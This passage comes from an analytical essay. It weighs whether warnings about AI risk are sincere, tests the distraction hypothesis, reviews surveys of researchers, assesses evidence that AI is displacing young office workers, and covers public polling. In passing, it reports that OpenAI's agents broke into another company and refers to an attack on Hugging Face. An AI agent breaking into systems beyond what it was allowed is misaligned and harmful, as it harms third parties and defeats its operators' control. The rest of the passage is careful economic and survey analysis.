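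Companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 is mixed evidence of their sincerity. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, which is what a company would do if it wanted a reputation for caution without having to act cautiously. But Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would dominate the industry. A company that sincerely feared AI might reason the same way, and even Coxon thinks Anthropic believes this. The broken pledge is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, though it is a good reason not to rely on such pledges.

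OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls. The halt set it back in a race with competitors, so it counts somewhat against the charge. But the halt was short, and it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, when doing nothing might have hurt OpenAI more.

Requests for a general slowdown are weaker evidence of sincerity. In July more than 1,000 tech employees, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. According to Insider.gr, Altman later told his staff that he was open to slowing OpenAI's pace, and Amodei called for outside evaluators as well as slower development. An executive risks little by supporting a slowdown that is unlikely to happen, and an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks one could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear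 treaties. A slowdown might also protect the companies already ahead. Admitting outside evaluators would be a riskier commitment if they could publish what they found.

It is also doubtful that alarming the public makes AI companies money. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the labs increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm. It compares them to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which would be poor advertising for an airline. After the Democrats' sweeping victory in the November midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9.3%. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* attributes the sell-off to fears of closer scrutiny of data centres and slower development. This suggests that public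 worry can cost the industry money. However, some of the political hostility was about electricity bills, and the companies named in the NDTV report are suppliers of chips, power equipment and computing capacity, not the labs giving the warnings.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint to US regulators alleging that OpenAI's agreements with employees discouraged them from reporting safety risks. A company that used danger as advertising would seem to have little reason to silence people who confirmed it. But a company might also welcome vague talk of future dangers while hiding specific faults in its current products, so the complaint doesn't rule out that OpenAI uses danger as advertising.

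The charge fails most clearly when applied to everyone. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and many of the academics who signed the 2023 statement have no AI company to promote. Some campaigners' careers do depend on the worry, but critics of AI also sell books, so discounting every speaker with a motive would rule out people on both sides. If the charge can explain every statement, it also predicts nothing, and it has been used to explain both Amodei's gloom about jobs and his later optimism.

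A self-interested warning is still weak evidence. Say you give a danger a 10% chance of being real, and you think a company would warn of it with probability 80% if it were real and 60% if it were not (the numbers are invented). After hearing the warning, you should raise your estimate only to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 13%

The estimate shouldn't fall, because a motive to exaggerate the danger doesn't make it less likely. The strength of an argument such as instrumental convergence depends on its premises, whoever repeats it.

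### The distraction hypothesis

The sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender set out the distraction hypothesis in a 2023 article for Scientific American. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises this line of criticism as the claim that talk of what AI might do one day diverts attention from harms that people can already demonstrate, and that this suits technology companies. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that talk of an AI doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

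Most versions of this argument treat job loss as one of the neglected problems. AFP, for instance, lists it beside discrimination against minorities. A sceptic who wanted to turn the argument against both worries would have to say that forecasts of mass unemployment are also a distraction, perhaps from the way employers already use AI to monitor staff and screen applicants. That separate claim is plausible, but the evidence about extinction talk doesn't test it.

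Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four particular effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. They find little support for any of the four effects.

| Claimed effect of existential risk talk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom |
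| Tech executives dominate policy and promote self-regulation | They were already powerful, and warnings of extreme risk strengthen the case for regulation |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | They still respond to present harms, as when Google withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians legislate for the future | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

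One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so readers may want to check the replies carefully. The replies mostly show that critics haven't proved their case. Even if ChatGPT started the investment boom, talk of superintelligence could have added to it. The Californian example partly supports the critics, because legislators spent time on a catastrophic-risk bill that never became law.

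The paper's main objection to the second premise is that total attention can grow, because an alarming subject can attract people who then learn about other problems. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that funding for ethics organisations had continued. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent a takeover.

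Whether present harms get less attention depends on how much total attention to AI grows. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, and then starts spending 40% of its AI time on extinction risk. Present harms get less time than before unless the total rises to about 167 hours. In general, if the new subject takes a share *s* of the time, the total has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) for present harms to get as much time as before. Steady interest in AI ethics is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show how much interest there would have been without warnings of extinction.

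Extinction hasn't always dominated the discussion either. According to Insider.gr's account of the Bloomberg article, AI's economic potential and risks got most of the attention for almost two years before the summer of 2026. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* says that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. It supports the shift, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks but still understand the existential threat. If talk of extinction had been holding back action on present harms, that action should have picked up once policymakers changed the subject. Checking whether it did would be a fairer test of the hypothesis than counting headlines.

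The philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticizes the Nature editorial on different grounds in *Big bang, low bar*. His title summarizes a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Who carries the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of error would be. For a threat to everyone alive, Price thinks the burden falls heavily on those who want to dismiss it.

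Price's example of getting this wrong is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price offers as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. He claims only that Nature couldn't have had the expertise to rule out AI exceeding that limit, and that calling the concerns "fearmongering narratives" was therefore close to reckless.

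Price is right that impatience isn't a good enough reason for an editorial to set aside a danger that leading scientists take seriously. But Nature also made a point about priorities, which his rule doesn't address. The captain of a leaking ship should still post a lookout for icebergs, but should keep most of the crew at the pumps. How many people to put on each job depends on what they could achieve there. Price wants researchers and regulators to deal with both kinds of risk together, so he and a moderate critic may not disagree much about this.

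### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on individuals in three online survey experiments in 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The first experiment began on 1 February with 3,000 Americans. The second began on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, so there were 10,800 participants in total. Some read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about existential risks from AI. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them uniform.

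Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. They realised this question might combine several things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

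The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
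| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms would fall. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm shows a fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. This could be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program may look minor after five headlines about the end of humanity. The same people rated immediate harms as more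 likely, though that result could easily be chance.

The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce the drop. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is very unlikely to have missed a drop of 0.42. But it differed from the second experiment. Only the second included Britons, and its participants each rated one statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third rated all the statements. The evidence is mixed on this measure and fairly consistent on the others.

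In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Job losses were among the immediate harms that concerned people most, along with misinformation, bias and ethical problems. The table gives effects for immediate harms as a category, so the experiments don't show how the headlines affected worry about jobs in particular. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally. Someone who took extinction literally should rate its impact much higher, so people may have used the top of the scale loosely.

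These are good experiments on a narrow question. They tested the effect of five headlines rather than years of news coverage, and the ratings let a person become more worried about one thing without becoming less worried about another. Institutions often have to choose, because a foundation can't spend the same money on both alignment research and auditing hiring software, and a graduate can work on only one of them at a time. Hanna, Bender and Nature were concerned largely with who sets the agenda and what regulators do. The experiments make it hard to claim that reading about extinction leaves ordinary people indifferent to present harms, but they don't measure funding, expertise or legislative time.

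### What the 3% means

Sceptics often quote a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Nature reported the figure on 21 April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, which traces it to a University College London study. That study, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part. About 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it, leaving 4,260 usable responses, mostly from people at universities and research organisations.

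One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, sometimes putting an answer in two or three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

None of these percentages is the share of researchers who think the outcome is likely. A researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance could reasonably name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening. These results therefore don't contradict the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave a median 5% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 7.1% also doesn't mean that 93% of researchers expect office workers to keep their jobs.

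The Cybernews survey asked about both priority and plausibility. Playtech.ro reports that most respondents thought the major risks came from how people might use AI. Yet 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it was not plausible at all. The sample is small and "major risk" is vaguer than extinction, but the answers to the two kinds of question differ greatly.

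The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0%. Adding it would bring the total to as much as 7.4%, slightly more than the figure for jobs. The answers were spread over so many categories that only about one researcher in ten named even the most common worry.

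The survey took place in June and July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It was also two years before the attack on Hugging Face, so researchers may well answer differently now.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The researchers' answers about worries fit that conclusion, but their answers about AGI fit it less well. When asked whether AGI was inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI or ask when it would come, so some of those who agreed may have had a distant and fairly ordinary technology in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable did have different worries from those who didn't. Existential risk or alignment was the top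 worry for 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who didn't, while hype was the top worry for 2% and 10% respectively.

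## Is AI already displacing office workers?

As of late 2026, AI has not caused mass unemployment among office workers in the United States, where most of the research comes from. Employers there are hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which suggests slow change, while Amodei has warned of heavy job losses within a few years. Researchers can test both views against labour data, which they cannot do for predictions of extinction.

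### How economists look for displacement

Displacement is hard to count because it depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose a bank used to hire 100 graduates a year and now hires 60 because software does the rest of the work. Forty fewer graduates get a job there each year, but nobody has been fired, and those who missed out probably don't know that software was the reason. Economists have to look for such losses indirectly, and every method misses some of them.

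Payroll records are the most precise source. They show whom a company is paying each month and cover enough people for researchers to track a group as narrow as programmers in their early twenties. But a payroll processor has records only for its own clients, and researchers can't tell from the records why a client stopped hiring.

Household surveys, such as the US government's monthly Current Population Survey, cover people at every kind of employer and people without jobs. However, they reach few people of any one age in any one occupation. The Current Population Survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, as *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out. Its count of unemployed programmers therefore leaves out people who have looked for programming work but never had a programming job, including graduates who have never worked.

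Job postings can show a change in demand before anyone is hired or fired, but employers sometimes post vacancies they have little intention of filling, and AI may encourage this by making advertisements easier to write. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes a study of 110 economies in which postings for occupations exposed to AI declined after the release of ChatGPT, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

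Snap, Cisco and Block have all given AI as the reason for layoffs, according to HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*. Such statements are the weakest evidence of displacement, because a company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to blame AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that until December 2025 AI was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting, though he invests in technology companies and so has a reason to play down the harm.

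Most of the best-known studies compare occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. If AI is displacing people, employment should fall in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. But exposed occupations also differ in other ways that could affect employment, such as employing more graduates and having more work that can be done from home.

This kind of comparison can also exaggerate the harm. Suppose two occupations would each employ 100 people, but ten people who would have joined the one exposed to AI join the other instead. The exposed occupation then employs 90 people, 18% fewer than the other's 110, even though everyone has a job.

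### The 19% gap

In the most discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed firms that remained ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

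Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 81% (0.89/1.10) of what it would have been had it kept pace with the rest, hence the headline figure of a 19% shortfall. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

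The gap sounds incompatible with a stable labour market, but the arithmetic is straightforward. Exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of young workers' jobs in the sample, so for every 100 jobs that workers of this age held in 2022:

| Occupations | Jobs in November 2022 | Change | Jobs in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 57 | −11% | 51 |
| Less exposed | 43 | +10% | 47 |
| All | 100 | −2% | 98 |

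Employment among young people fell only about 2% overall, because growth in other occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. The decline is also hard to see in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and those in exposed occupations held fewer than six of every 100 jobs. An 11% fall in those jobs removes about 0.6 of a job per 100, while total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. If exposed young workers had done as well as their peers, total employment would have risen only about 1.2 points more.

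Very little of the gap comes from firing. People left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, and hiring fell. Pay hardly changed, although the data cover only base salaries, and many office workers also receive bonuses or shares.

The best reason to suspect that AI is reducing young workers' employment is that the decline varies with how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, with no such decline where people mainly work with the AI. Employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. A general slump in hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

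### Reasons to doubt the 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. Their own checks give good reasons for caution. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from 18 percentage points to 9, and is only marginally significant. This adjustment may go too far. If AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, it would hit graduate-heavy occupations hard, so adjusting for education would also remove some of AI's effect.

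Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and had already happened by the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 points took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal can't be the whole explanation.

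The ADP sample is also unrepresentative, because ADP's clients tend to be large and the study follows only firms that survived. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points, not clearly different from zero, in the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole economy, but it is more reliable for the offices that this dispute is mostly about.

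New companies could also be creating jobs that the ADP sample misses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from AI show up before job creation. If so, early figures would make the eventual effect look worse than it will be.

The US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* found a similar decline using government records and a different method. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The government records cover far more employers than ADP's data, so the decline is probably real.

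The timing, however, makes it harder to blame AI. The working paper describes the fall in hiring as immediate after ChatGPT's release. But Employ America, a think tank, points out that in September 2023, ten months after the release, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Large employers may have adopted it earlier than most, and some may have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Still, it is hard to believe that the software itself was already doing so many people's work.

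### Is remote work to blame?

The main rival explanation is that companies whose staff work from home have less reason to hire beginners. A new analyst learns a lot by sitting near an experienced one, and a manager who can't offer that may prefer to hire someone who needs no training.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this in *The Broken Ladder* using online professional profiles and job advertisements. According to Fortune (2026), they analysed 243 million hires and 407 million postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of jobs going to junior staff fell to between 8 and 11 points below its 2019 level.

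On its own, AI exposure predicts this decline well. When one occupation was two standard deviations more exposed than another, its junior share of hires fell by about 5 points more. But suitability for remote work predicts a fall of about the same size. When Lambert and Schindler included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

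The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall on nearly the same jobs. The Harvard economist David Deming gives the correlation between the two as 0.77 in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Squaring that gives 0.59, so 59% of the variation in AI exposure goes along with variation in remote work, and only the other 41% helps to tell their effects apart. In a simple model with both factors, this overlap makes the margin of error on each effect about 1.6 times as wide (1/√0.41).

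Deming's point about timing is easier to interpret. The junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. AI can't have caused that part of the decline, which is roughly half the total, but it could have caused some of the 3 to 6 points that came later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller role for remote work. When they controlled for it using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell only from 18 points to 15. Exposed young workers also fell behind in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied the rival method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

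Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes a beginner's job therefore counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study. The payroll data are probably a more reliable record of who has a job, but the profiles come from four countries and many more employers.

Both explanations could be partly right, and they may be connected. A company that has learned to assign work online and judge it by the file that comes back has already done much of the preparation for giving that work to software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

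### The graduates of 2026

If AI is shutting young people out of office work, it should show up among new graduates, who look for such jobs every summer. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to examine recent graduates' employment in June, July and August 2026. They thought this might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI to make an effect detectable.

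They looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two points higher in summer, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers rather than with the spring. They found no spike, and unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees.

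The official unemployment rate excludes anyone who hasn't recently looked for work, which may include discouraged graduates. Fairlie and Wu therefore added people who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work.

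There is other evidence against a crisis confined to graduates in jobs exposed to AI. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, and that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* finds that employment in exposed occupations fell among young people without degrees but grew among graduates.

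These results rule out a collapse in the graduate job market but not a moderate effect, because the survey reaches few recent graduates. Suppose, for illustration, that it reached 1,500 of them each summer and 7% were unemployed. The margin of error on the year-to-year change would be about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point rise could easily go unnoticed.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of this harm, because a graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed but 42% were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. Underemployment among graduates was common long before ChatGPT, so the 42% isn't a measure of AI's effect. But it shows how the 19% gap and a fairly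 normal unemployment rate could both be correct, since young people whom employers don't hire for exposed jobs mostly find something else to do.

### What happens at firms that buy AI

Exposure measures only what AI could do, so data on which firms use it would be more informative. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 American firms to records of their staff. The firms that spent the most on AI later increased employment by about 10%, and entry-level employment by 12%. Employment at firms that spent little did not change significantly.

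This is evidence against the idea that companies buy AI and then dismiss their junior staff, but it doesn't show that AI creates jobs. Growing companies with money to spend are more likely to try new software, so growth could explain the AI spending. Two of the authors work for Ramp, which sells companies the payment cards that supplied the spending data, and the third works for the firm that supplied the staffing data.

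Even if AI did make these firms grow, other firms could have shrunk as a result. For example, two firms with 100 employees each might compete for the same customers. If one adopts AI, wins business from the other and grows to 110 people while its rival shrinks to 80, a study of adopters would report 10% growth, although the two firms together had lost ten jobs. The rival's layoffs wouldn't look like AI displacement, because it never bought any AI.

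The heavy spenders also spent little. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* puts their average at $33.67 per employee per month in the first three months, compared with $2.78 for the light spenders. For a firm of 100 people, that is about $40,000 a year, less than the cost of one junior analyst. Most of these firms were probably buying tools for their existing staff, although $40,000 could buy a lot of work from AI. The data end in February 2026, so any firm the study followed for two full years had adopted AI by early 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

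Freelancers are probably the clearest case of displacement so far. Clients can stop using a translator without dismissing anyone, so the effect appears quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research it cites found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. It also describes national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment.

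Managers' plans suggest that employers will continue to hire fewer beginners for routine work. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity for a long time. They told some, chosen at random, that the work was standardised, and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work required judgement and context. Being junior therefore matters less than doing work that is easy to specify and check, but junior staff do a lot of that work.

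The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners but also of experienced workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced workers would rise because firms would need them to supervise the AI. The managers were only reporting expectations, and German firms were also coping with a recession. By contrast, *The Capability Transfer* reports that American employers planned in spring 2026 to hire 5.6% more graduates from that year's class, after planning the previous autumn to hire 2.4% fewer.

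### Tasks, projects and finished products

Employment figures show what companies have done with AI, which may be much less than AI can do. Tests of whole projects measure its ability more directly. When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent could automate only 2.5% of its projects, although AI was already scoring well on shorter tasks.

A simple model shows how both could be true. Suppose an agent has to get all 20 steps of a project right and never catches its own mistakes. If its chance of getting each step right is *p*, its chance of success is *p*²⁰.

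| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| 83% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that finishes almost no projects may therefore be competent at most of the steps, and a modest improvement in reliability could take it from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The model simplifies real projects, where some mistakes don't matter and agents can correct others. Still, it is a reason not to treat 2.5% as proof that AGI is far away, especially after another year of rapid progress.

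It also works as a warning about impressive demonstrations. Studies of software developers have found that AI raised the amount of code they wrote by far more than the number of finished releases. Code is only one part of a release. Someone has to decide what to build, review it, test it with users and fix what goes wrong. If writing code takes a fraction *c* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, output grows by a factor of

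1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

If coding takes 40% of the work on a release (*c* = 0.4) and AI makes it ten times as fast (*k* = 10), a developer completes only 56% more releases. Even if the code appeared instantly, the increase would be 67%. In the case Shumer described, where he left his computer for four hours and came back to a working app, AI had also taken over much of the testing. Employers will need fewer developers only if the whole process speeds up and demand for software doesn't grow to match.

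The Census Bureau's survey of firms measures the share that use AI. That share was 3.7% in September 2023, the first reading, and has risen a great deal since. But a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has handed its accounts to an AI agent, so a high share would not imply that AI was doing much of the work.

Slow adoption has two possible explanations, with different implications for AGI. Patel thinks companies would rush to use AI if it could do people's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor think even a very capable system would take years to spread. New companies might help settle this, because they have no old procedures to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have fewer employees, who are more senior and more technical. If such companies can do the same work as established ones with far fewer people,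 slow adoption is holding back displacement at the established companies. If they end up hiring as many people as companies always have, Patel is probably right.

### How much displacement, and how near is AGI?

Together, the studies make it likely that AI has displaced some freelancers and made it harder for young people to enter certain office jobs. AI could account for most of the decline in junior hiring since 2022, or for very little of it if remote work and a weak market for new hires explain the rest. There is no good evidence that experienced office workers have lost their jobs to AI in large numbers. AI has not caused a white-collar collapse, but low unemployment does not prove that it has harmed nobody.

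The implications for AGI are weaker. A decline in junior hiring is what one would expect if AGI were near, but it is also what one would expect if AI were merely good enough to summarise documents and answer customers' questions. The absence of mass displacement is not very informative either, because few people expected it by now. Say there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and that mass displacement by the end of 2026 had a 10% chance of happening if it is and a 3% chance if it isn't. These numbers are invented, but they give

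(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.97 × 0.8) ≈ 19%

The estimate barely falls. The same absence in 2030 would be much stronger evidence, because someone who thinks in 2026 that AGI is near should expect large effects by 2030.

Future hiring patterns would help to settle what is happening to junior staff. If remote work is to blame, companies that bring people back to the office should start hiring beginners again, even if they use a lot of AI. If AI is to blame, the gap should keep widening in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it, including those that nobody does from home. If the gap closes when hiring recovers generally, that would suggest young people had mostly suffered from a market with little hiring or firing.

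Amodei's forecast can come true only if job losses spread beyond young workers. The clearest sign would be a rise in dismissals among workers in their thirties and forties in jobs exposed to AI, followed by long unemployment because the jobs they retrained for were disappearing too. If those workers instead keep their jobs while their firms produce more, that would support the economists who expect AI to leave plenty of work for people.

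The best early evidence that AGI was near would be AI completing most of the projects that people sell, in many fields, without anyone having to step in. This could happen a year or two before employment changed. If AI passed tests of this ability for several years and companies still needed people to finish the job, the tests would be missing something important about work. Employment figures from 2028 onwards should be more informative than any so far, because the scenarios that Korinek and colleagues modelled hardly diverge before then.

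## What the public fears, and how much priority it gives AI

Most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, though economists can't yet find mass displacement in the employment figures. Many also see at least some risk that AI will destroy humanity. Yet few voters put AI among their top issues, and its salience (pollsters' term for how highly people rank an issue) has stayed low.

### Fear for jobs

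Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs.

Other pollsters have asked similar questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers an annual survey with Bentley University, and CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) covers a June Ipsos poll that asked people about their own households.

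| Pollster | Question | Share expecting or fearing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Number of US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% |
| Gallup | Number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 79% |
| CBS News | Number of US jobs, no period given | 65% |
| Reuters | Losing one's own job, or someone in the household losing theirs | 53% |

Oddly, more people expect losses over ten years than over twenty. This may be because 14% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Of the rest, 83% expected fewer jobs. CBS News asked whether AI would "increase, decrease, or not have any impact on" the number of jobs, and 18% chose an increase, more than three times Pew's share. The CBS question gave no date, so some people may have been thinking about the next year or two.

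These answers don't show that most Americans accept Amodei's forecast. "Fewer jobs" could mean a fall of 1% or of 50%, and none of the questions mentions AGI or office work. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he worries about self-driving trucks. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to workers, but that threat could include lower pay or closer monitoring as well as unemployment.

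People may also worry less about themselves than about the country. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in April that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. The 53% in the Reuters poll isn't necessarily a big change, because more than half of Americans can fear for a job in their household even if most workers feel safe. For example, if 30% of workers feared for their jobs, and partners' fears were unrelated, 51% of two-worker households would include someone who was afraid (1 − 0.7²).

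### Why fear of extinction ranges from 27% to 63%

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

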